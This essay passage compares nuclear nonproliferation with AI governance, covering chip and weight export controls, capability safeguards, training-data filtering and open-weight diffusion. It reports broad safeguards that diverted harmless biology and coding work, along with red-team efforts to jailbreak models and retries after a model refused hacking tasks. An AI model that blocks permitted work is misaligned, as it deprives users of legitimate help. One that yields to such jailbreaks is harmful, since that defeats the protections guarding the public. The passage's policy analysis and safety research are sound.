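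Miller advises the United States not to insist on the gold standard, advice that the policy's stricter supporters dislike. If Washington insists, he argues, buyers can turn to Russia, and Washington loses the influence that comes with supplying them. He would rely on quieter diplomacy and the threat of sanctions to stop buyers from enriching uranium.

### Countries that could make bomb material but built no bomb

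An enrichment or reprocessing plant gives a country nuclear latency, the ability to make bomb material without having decided to build a bomb. According to Miller, Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach's 2015 dataset of such plants shows that 21 countries developed them without acquiring weapons. Ten more countries built bombs, so about a third of the 31 that ever had such a plant went on to acquire weapons.

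That share does not mean that a country opening a commercial enrichment plant has a one-in-three chance of building a bomb. Several of the ten built their plants to make a bomb, so the plants did not lead them to seek one. Some of the 21, such as South Korea, never got beyond laboratory work. But every country that has built a bomb had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and two of them still have no power reactor.

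Fifteen of the 21 had power programmes. Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands still have enrichment plants, and Iran had several before the 2025 strikes. The other nine were Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Italy, Romania, South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan and Yugoslavia, and most stopped decades ago. Sensitive plants are therefore less permanent than suppliers feared when they tried to limit the number of plants, although cost and American pressure helped to close them.

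Critics of nuclear power say that this latency is a form of proliferation, because it leaves many governments close to having a bomb. Miller replies that a country without nuclear weapons cannot start a nuclear war. He also thinks that Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden might have gone further toward a bomb without timely intelligence and the threat of sanctions. His reply is weaker now than in 2017, because the United States and Israel have since attacked Iran twice over a bomb it had not built. Fuhrmann argues in *Influence Without Arms* (2024) that latency can help a country deter its enemies and gain influence, but can also bring conflict and arms races.

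### Why most countries stopped short

The simplest explanation is that most governments never wanted a bomb. Miller's data include 28 countries that had nuclear power programmes and did not pursue weapons, and only four of them (Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia) seriously considered it. A bomb is of little use to a country without a dangerous enemy, and it may give the neighbours a reason to build their own. Kroenig's estimates imply that a country with a lasting rival has about eleven times the risk of getting the bomb compared with a country without one, but they are so uncertain that there may be no effect.

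Kroenig himself argues that what countries can do explains the pattern better than what they want. Countries with a steel industry and a large electricity system had about 31 times the risk of those without. Ability is a convincing explanation for countries that could not have built a bomb, but much less so for Canada, Italy, Germany or Japan. They had the industry, the reactors and at least some experience of the sensitive steps, so something other than ability must explain why they stopped short.

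Alliances are a large part of the explanation. In Kroenig's main model, a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state lowers the risk by 83 percent, again with wide uncertainty. Gartzke and Kroenig cite separate work by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber that also finds that nuclear guarantees reduce the incentive to build weapons. An alliance reduces the protected country's need for a bomb and lets its protector discourage it from building one by threatening to leave. But Britain and France both built bombs while allied with the United States, partly because they did not want to depend on it.

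This restraint may be weakening. Chevreuil (2026) describes renewed debate about "friendly proliferation", the idea that Washington might let some allies get the bomb. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, had raised the idea in earlier writing, but on taking office he said the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation, particularly in Europe. According to Chevreuil, the administration's approach to non-proliferation norms has kept fears of friendly proliferation alive. An ally that doubts American protection has more reason to want a bomb and less to lose by building one.

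Sanctions probably do more to discourage countries from starting weapons programmes than to make them stop. Miller concedes that unilateral American sanctions have not been very effective at ending existing programmes. The United States never imposed them on France, and it waived them for India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders believed that giving up the bomb would not end sanctions that were also aimed at apartheid. The United States also has less power through nuclear trade than it once did. When Miller wrote, some 60 reactors were under construction worldwide, and American companies had won export orders for only four of them. Washington can still threaten a country's access to banks, trade and military aid, but a threat to cut off reactor fuel now often depends on Russia.

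The effect of norms is the hardest to measure. North Korea is the only country that joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state and later built a bomb, but this is limited evidence of the treaty's effect because governments planning a bomb had good reason not to join. In Japan, the treaty, the American alliance, the interests of the power industry and public revulsion at nuclear weapons all favoured restraint, so no one can say how much each contributed. Still, the treaty made restraint easier to maintain by giving each country some assurance that its neighbours were not building bombs either.

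Cost has mattered least to countries determined to build nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea succeeded despite being poor, while Iraq spent billions of dollars and failed. Cost may have mattered more to governments with only a mild interest, which could abandon a weapons programme without feeling much less safe.

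## Which part of AI would correspond to enrichment?

Suppliers could sell power reactors without selling the means to make a bomb, because bomb material came from separate enrichment and reprocessing plants. Anyone who wants to treat AI the same way has to decide which part of it corresponds to those plants. Writers who borrow from nuclear policy usually pick the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments instead placed new restrictions on finished models and on skills such as hacking.

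### Who compares AI with nuclear technology

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed "something like an IAEA" for AI far beyond human ability. Any project above a set level of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests, and the agency could restrict how widely a developer released its system. Companies and open-source developers could build anything below that level without a licence or an audit.

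The founders were describing a regulator with powers over the technology itself, a step towards the international authority that American consultants proposed in 1946. The real IAEA is weaker and cannot forbid a country to enrich uranium.

In *Chips for Peace*, named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who had worked at OpenAI, proposed copying the nuclear bargain as well as the inspections. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undercutting the scheme, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. The benefits might include subsidised use of AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. Some developing countries think the IAEA's aid programmes have fallen short of their aims, so O'Keefe would have recipients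 help write the terms from the start.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had the narrower aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small "pariah states". They expected the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that went too far. Their plan is more like guarding bomb material against theft than asking South Korea not to reprocess spent fuel.

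The closest thing to a supplier agreement in 2026 came from the G7 group of rich democracies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports attempts there to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most capable models. The scheme would be much less generous than Eisenhower's offer of help to almost anyone who would accept it.

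### Chips and data centres

A developer creates a model in a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, over weeks or months. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", and O'Keefe likewise treats chips as the counterpart of highly enriched uranium in nuclear controls.

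Comparing chips to uranium is slightly inaccurate because a reactor or a bomb uses up uranium, whereas a chip is a machine that remains after doing its work, like a centrifuge. Developers measure the work of training in arithmetic operations, much as enrichment companies measure theirs in SWU, and training produces the weights. The table separates the comparisons made in the three proposals from those inferred from how the two technologies work.

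| Nuclear technology | AI | Origin of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA | An inspectorate for the largest AI projects | OpenAI |
| Enriched uranium | Advanced chips | O'Keefe; Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Secret weapons designs | Model weights and research ideas | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Centrifuges | Advanced chips | Inferred |
| Separative work | Arithmetic operations in training | Inferred |
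| Uranium leaving the plant | Model weights | Inferred |
| Buying reactor fuel | Using a model over the internet | Inferred |

Under a chip policy, suppliers would withhold large clusters of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Other countries could still buy ordinary computers and use models that run elsewhere. This is conceivable because the supply chain depends on very few companies. When O'Keefe wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could build the machines that print them. China was trying to develop its own chip industry, which would seriously weaken any policy that left China out.

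Inspectors could count chips, as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor. Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers to obtain a licence that names the chips and the buyer. Officials would then visit data centres to check the chips against these records, use sealed cameras to monitor the sites between visits, and search for undeclared sites by satellite.

The chips could also help to report where they are. A trusted computer sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply sets an upper limit on the distance:

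distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 km away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would locate chips to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. They suggest chips could also be designed to stop working unless the supplier renewed their authorisation, or not to connect to large clusters. They don't claim such features would be perfect, and O'Keefe adds that nobody knows how well they would withstand a well-resourced government.

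The United States came close to a general policy on chips in January 2025. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule sorted all countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under American arms embargoes faced the tightest, and everyone else fell in between. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

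The US government has since preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The next month President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. In mid-2026 Chatham House still described the administration as preferring bilateral partnerships, citing data centres in the Emirates and Norway as examples.

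The Gulf deals therefore look rather like 123 agreements, with terms that depend on the buyer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) supported secure data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to stop the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. But a 123 agreement relies on IAEA inspections, and no international body inspects chips.

The difficulty with such sales is the one that enrichment plants pose. Biden's rule used 10²⁶ operations of training as a threshold for controlling a model's weights. If each of 35,000 chips sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for this generation, the time to reach the threshold is:

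10²⁶ ÷ (35,000 × 10¹⁵) = 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days

A data centre that a country bought to serve its hospitals and banks could therefore train a model of that size in about a month, if the country had the staff and the data. Similarly, an enrichment plant sized to fuel one reactor could produce material for a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building chips that can run models but can't train them without separate permission, a partial safeguard that centrifuges never had.

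### The weights of the strongest models

A government that lets chips spread could still try to keep the weights of its best models at home, so that other countries would use the models without having copies. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on weights because anyone who has them can remove the developer's safeguards and adapt the model for attacks. They would guard against hackers, disloyal staff, and foreign governments that pressure researchers who travel. O'Keefe warns against sharing weights too freely as part of a bargain, since a country could take them and then leave the agreement. The NPT has the same weakness, because a member that leaves keeps its enrichment plant.

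Nuclear accounting would be little use for detecting whether someone had copied a model's weights. Inspectors at a plant look for missing material, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Even a model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up only 2 terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors would have to examine the developer's security, including who can access the weights and how much data leaves the building, and even a good result would not prove that nobody had already made a copy.

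China proposed controls of roughly this kind on 16 October 2026, in a draft covering 23 AI technologies. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article (Rong Zhihui 荣智慧, 2026), the draft restricts a model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) or ranks among the world's ten most capable. A company with such a model would need permission to transfer or license the technology abroad, to let a foreign buyer take control, or to install an unpublished model on foreign servers. Foreigners could still use the model through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The wider list is only a proposal, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

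The draft exempts technology that is already public. By Rong's account, it would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, whose weights are secret, but have no real effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a top-ten model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology under Chinese control, because rules meant only to prevent the misuse of dangerous tools would be stricter for models that anyone can download. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, before Beijing ordered the parties to undo the deal.

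The exemption also has a practical reason. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Publishing weights is a bigger step than releasing reprocessing chemistry at Geneva in 1955, because a country that read the Geneva papers still had to build a plant and find used fuel, while a country that downloads a model needs only enough chips to run it.

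### Particular capabilities

The third possibility is to let everyone use a strong model but block its few most dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Developers train models to refuse such requests and run filters to detect them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the way companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. In principle, this approach comes closest to what nuclear suppliers wanted, since customers would keep nearly all of the technology's value.

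Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in 2026. In April it gave Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, the company then developed Fable 5 to bring Mythos's abilities to the public, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and other fields. Before launch, Anthropic, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that nobody had found a universal "jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. Testing can't prove that a safeguard will keep working, and the company expected that someone would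 eventually find a universal jailbreak.

The US government began setting up its own test for dangerous AI skills on 2 June 2026, when President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

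The benchmark leaves out biological weapons, and outsiders can't see where it sets the threshold. The IAEA, by contrast, publishes its significant quantities, so any government can work out whether a plant is worrying. The administration finished its AI framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

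On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could act without a framework. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

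Just Security thinks the department probably relied on its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used this power for chip sales to China, but never so broadly for an AI model. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request and launched it widely only after the administration agreed in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". That seems a fair description of June and July, despite the executive order's disclaimer.

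The government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, which the company said amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The Council on Foreign Relations mentioned two other possible explanations. Anthropic may have shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, or the order may have continued a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models.

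If Anthropic's account is right, it shows how hard this line is to draw, because someone who can find a flaw to fix it can also find one to exploit. By Rong's account, China's draft tries to separate the two by banning exports of technology that generates malicious code and placing a milder restriction on technology that finds vulnerabilities. The same enrichment machine can also serve civilian and military purposes, but an inspector can measure the percentage of uranium-235 that comes out, and there is no comparable measurement for a report of a software flaw.

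### Using a model without owning it

The closest parallel to buying reactor fuel is using a model over the internet. The customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API) to the developer's chips, which run the model and return the answer. The customer pays for each use and never holds the weights. A country with no large data centres can use very capable AI this way, just as the Emirates have nuclear electricity without centrifuges.

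Some AI proposals also follow the reasoning behind fuel guarantees. CNAS wanted the United States to help other countries get useful AI applications, so they would feel less need for their own frontier computing power. O'Keefe's subsidised access would serve a similar purpose and also compensate countries for the restrictions they accept.

Remote access gives the supplier more control than fuel sales do. A uranium company cannot watch what happens in its customer's reactor, so inspectors have to visit, but an AI company handles every request. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it detect and study jailbreaks. That may deter a foreign ministry or a hospital from using the service.

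An AI supplier can also cut off access much faster than a nuclear fuel supplier. A reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can store extra fuel. Even India had a grace period before its American uranium stopped. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was disabling the models. Chatham House notes that the European Union had been offered Mythos earlier that month, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) presents the episode as a warning to foreign customers not to build their future on American AI. The harm was limited because those customers lost two models for 19 days and could still use others, but grievances over supply can last, as Iran's decades of complaints about Eurodif show.

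An AI equivalent of the IAEA's fuel bank would be hard to design. The bank can safely hand over low-enriched uranium because the buyer would need an enrichment plant to turn it into bomb material. Handing over a reserve copy of a model's weights would give customers what the supplier meant to withhold. The reserve would have to be a working data centre where a trusted body ran the model for customers without releasing the weights.

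A supplier could put such a data centre in the customer's own country, much like the sealed enrichment plant that American companies might run in Saudi Arabia. The customer would get a more dependable service, but the supplier would have to worry about theft and seizure. China's draft comes very close to a policy of selling fuel while withholding the enrichment plant. It treats putting the data centre in the customer's country as a restricted export if the model is unpublished and meets one of the tests, but it does not restrict ordinary remote access.

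The American order of June extended the restrictions to use of the model itself, which is comparable to the United States ending sales of nuclear fuel. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients that requests sent through an API to a controlled model might need their own export controls, even when an automated system sent them.

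## Could AI's dangerous part be withheld without losing its value?

Some specialised knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious, could probably be withheld without losing AI's value. Researchers have trained small AI models that lack such knowledge but are otherwise about as good as models that have it. Hacking ability is much harder to withhold, because it depends on the programming skill that AI companies sell. In both cases, the leading companies can expect to keep an ability to themselves for months, whereas centrifuges took decades to spread.

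Five conditions made it possible to sell reactors while restricting enrichment and reprocessing, though nuclear technology never met all of them fully.

| Condition | Nuclear record |
|---|---|
| The dangerous step is a small share of the value | Enrichment costs about 5 percent of a reactor's income, and reprocessing usually loses money |
| Suppliers can sell the product without the means of making it | Reactor fuel reveals nothing about centrifuges, and a buyer would need a plant to turn it into bomb material |
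| The step is hard to copy | True for decades, but Kemp thinks nearly any country could now build a basic centrifuge |
| Inspectors can see it | True of reactors and large plants, but not of small centrifuge plants |
| The technical threshold stays put | One significant quantity takes about 5,800 SWU, whatever machine does the work |

### Models that never learned dangerous biology

An AI model learns from a large collection of text, so the most direct way to withhold a subject is to delete it from the collection. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the strictest version, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words,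 about 8 percent of all documents. For a milder version, they used a small AI classifier to keep some of the harmless documents among these. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

The unfiltered model got about half the answers right on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, where guessing would get a quarter right. On a harder version that stops a model from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other knowledge and common sense.

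The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. A few hundred steps of further training usually undo the safeguards that developers add after the main training, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, though, so a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The test and dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though both contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge.

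Filtering does little good if the model can look the answer up. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. Another safeguard, added after training, prevented this, but no defence survived an attack that combined extra training with the passage. The tests measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to make anything, and the models were less capable than other open models of their size.

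The filtered model's ability to use supplied text could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights secret. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could give everyone the filtered model but connect it to a database of the hazardous material only for trusted users. That would be quite close to selling reactors while keeping control of uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing.

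In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. They removed medical content, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep biology. When they filtered single tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power, and did more damage to biology. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on the biology exam.

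A company that wanted to sell several versions would have to train a filtered model for each, which is too expensive for the largest models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the restricted subjects into removable parts of a single model. In each layer they modified, the output is:

core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment, training on virology text always changed the virology module but changed the shared core only about half the time, so most of what the model learned about virology ended up in the module. Switching the module off then had nearly the same effect as never training on the subject. This held for models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and one training run replaced five.

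The team trained one module on cybersecurity research papers but left ordinary program code in the core's training data. They then measured how well the model predicted such papers, which is weak evidence of whether it could break into a computer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and warns of high costs and filtering errors. Nobody has published a comparable test on a near-frontier model, which might be able to infer the missing biology from the material left in.

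The blocks that companies use today are cruder. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that its diversions on all subjects affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure is similar to enrichment's share of a reactor's income, but it measures sessions rather than value. Anthropic's own protein designers had used the unrestricted version to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, so a drug company could lose most of the benefit it wanted from the model. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it started with a very broad block because the alternative was to delay the release. It later narrowed the block.

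### Hacking comes with programming

Anthropic restricted its model Mythos Preview in April 2026, and attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in important software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Defenders need the same skill as attackers, and may have to write a working attack to check that a flaw is real.

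A developer can try to leave hacking out of a model's training. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. Anthropic still had to divert risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which suggests that models learn much of hacking anyway once they program well enough.

Anthropic instead restricted who could use the skill. About 50 organisations got Mythos Preview at first, and they found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and hospital systems. But the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced cyber tools. The nuclear policy never required exceptions on that scale, because most countries with reactors could buy their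 fuel.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that were strong but imprecise. They stopped the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, but they also blocked harmless work. When the US government lifted its export controls at the end of June, the company said some routine coding and debugging would also go to Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026).

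A diverted customer still gets an answer from a capable model and loses only the difference between two generations of AI, which makes the restriction bearable. But to keep the newest hacking skill from the public, Anthropic also has to withhold some of the newest programming skill, which is much of what its customers pay for.

Access has since widened. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme through which security teams can apply to use models with fewer blocks. Anthropic offers the model described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to vetted organisations. OpenAI has a similar two-tier system for security researchers, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

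### Can a company sell answers without giving away the model?

Unlike a buyer of reactor fuel, someone who buys answers from an AI model can use them to imitate the model. In a method called distillation, a rival developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the replies, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distill its Claude models. With Fable 5, it began diverting requests that looked like distillation to Opus 4.8, as it does with requests about hacking and biology. But a determined rival could spread its questions across many accounts and make them look like ordinary work, and any useful answer could serve as training material. Monitoring can slow distillation, but Anthropic cannot remove the risk without closing the service.

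An AI's answers can also be dangerous in themselves, because working attack code, unlike reactor fuel, is ready to use as a weapon. An AI supplier therefore has to judge individual requests, and people keep finding ways to disguise harmful ones.

### Months instead of decades

In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they hacked about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. The seven-month estimate comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the four-month estimate, which comes from 70 smaller tasks, somewhat more because it simulated the attack on only a few networks.

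Other measurements are in the same range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months in overall ability since January. In October it estimated a gap of six to seven months in hacking, according to its *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private-test figure may be more accurate.

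Centrifuges spread far more slowly. Even with the designs Khan stole, Pakistan took about ten years to become able to make weapons-grade uranium. Kemp's two-year figure for countries that worked alone covers only the design.

The two kinds of spread differ somewhat. The measured lag is how long a handful of well-equipped companies, mostly Chinese, take to catch up with their American rivals. If these companies kept their weights secret, the ability would have reached only a few more developers, much as centrifuges reached a few more governments. But they publish the weights, so the ability reaches everyone at once. A government could stop its own companies from publishing, but China's October draft exempts models that are already public. The American framework reportedly does not cover open models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,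 it didn’t*.

When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again. An attempt at the simulated network attack cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with about $85 with the closed models.

### A threshold that moves

Enrichment machines have become far more efficient, but the separative work needed for a bomb's worth of uranium has not changed since 1945. Inspectors can therefore set a lasting limit in kilograms or percentages. The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability, by contrast, keeps falling. The pairs below use Epoch AI's estimates of training operations and its index of overall ability.

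| Earlier model | Later model with a similar or higher score | Computing power, later model as a share of earlier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023: 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, score 126 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025: 4.2 × 10²⁴, score 146 | one-fifth |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 3.3 × 10²⁵, score 142 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025: 4.0 × 10²⁴, score 142 | one-eighth |
| Grok 4, July 2025: 5.0 × 10²⁶, score 147 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026: 5.8 × 10²⁴, score 148 | about one-86th |

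These pairs do not give a reliable rate. Epoch AI labels the figure for Grok 4 speculative, some companies train more efficiently than others, and distillation can make a later model seem to need less computing power than it would have needed if trained from scratch. The first pair does give a rough minimum for the rate of decline. If the computing power needed for GPT-4's ability fell only fivefold in the 2.7 years between the two models, it would have halved about every 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2 was much better than GPT-4, so the true decline was probably faster.

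The Biden administration's rule and China's draft both set a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In the last pair, Grok 4 is above that threshold and Kimi K2.5 is far below it, though the two score about the same. A government could lower the threshold every year, but the rule would then cover more and more ordinary companies. China's draft partly avoids this problem by also covering the ten most capable models, even if they fall below the threshold. That keeps the list short, but a model drops off it when ten others become better, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

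A falling threshold also makes inspection harder. In the earlier example, 35,000 chips needed about a month to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. At the same speed per chip, 2,000 chips could train Kimi K2.5 in about as long:

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,000 × 10¹⁵) = 2.9 million seconds, or about 34 days

Inspectors could probably find the larger site, but the smaller one would be harder to find, like a hidden centrifuge hall. Once someone has trained a model, there may be nothing distinctive to find. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the best AI models from a year earlier or less.

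RAND, an American research institute, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and noted that governing physical things differs from governing non-physical ones. Encryption is a discouraging precedent. The United States treated strong encryption software as a munition until the 1990s, then largely gave up restricting it, partly because foreigners could already get it elsewhere. AI falls between nuclear technology and encryption, because training the strongest models takes a lot of hardware but copying them takes very little.

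### When the restricted item is the main product

Governments could restrict exports of enrichment plants fairly easily because they own much of the industry. The Russian and Chinese producers are state companies, the French state controls Orano, and the British and Dutch governments own two-thirds of Urenco. These companies earn their money by enriching uranium for customers, so refusing to sell enrichment plants costs them little and keeps out competitors.

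An AI company may have to withhold the product it depends on for revenue. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion and attributes its growth to programming and other tasks done by AI agents (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to withdraw a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. It had an interest in saying so, but it is probably right, because no developer has a safeguard that nobody can get around.

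Restricting a model also costs a company more as its rivals catch up. Cloutier and colleagues judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming and agent tasks as Fable. If Fable keeps diverting a customer's harmless work, the customer can switch to a model without such blocks, and the company then loses money without making anyone safer.

Private ownership also lets companies decide who gets access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. Anthropic consulted the American government but set the security requirements and chose the partners itself, including operators of essential services abroad. In nuclear trade, governments make such choices through agreements that legislatures can review. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to host large projects of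 this kind.

### The case against nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nonproliferation as a model for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predict that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about the risks and to concentrate on strengthening society's resilience to misuse and accidents. They think drastic measures meant to control a superintelligent AI could make matters much worse.

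They argue in part that good and bad uses of a model often involve the same requests. A request for a persuasive email, for example, looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. The email provider and the recipient's bank are better placed to stop the fraud, whichever model wrote the message. The evidence on hacking supports this view, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whoever makes it. The biology experiments support it less, since most people have no use for the knowledge that the researchers removed.

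A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. It suggests that governments have neglected resilience because restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than the slow work of improving many institutions. It warns that governments which put off that work may have to take harsher measures later, with worse results.

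Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from rules for particular sectors. A rule for AI in hospitals, for instance, can address a specific danger and rely on a specific regulator, whereas a worldwide agency would first need governments to agree on what it would control.

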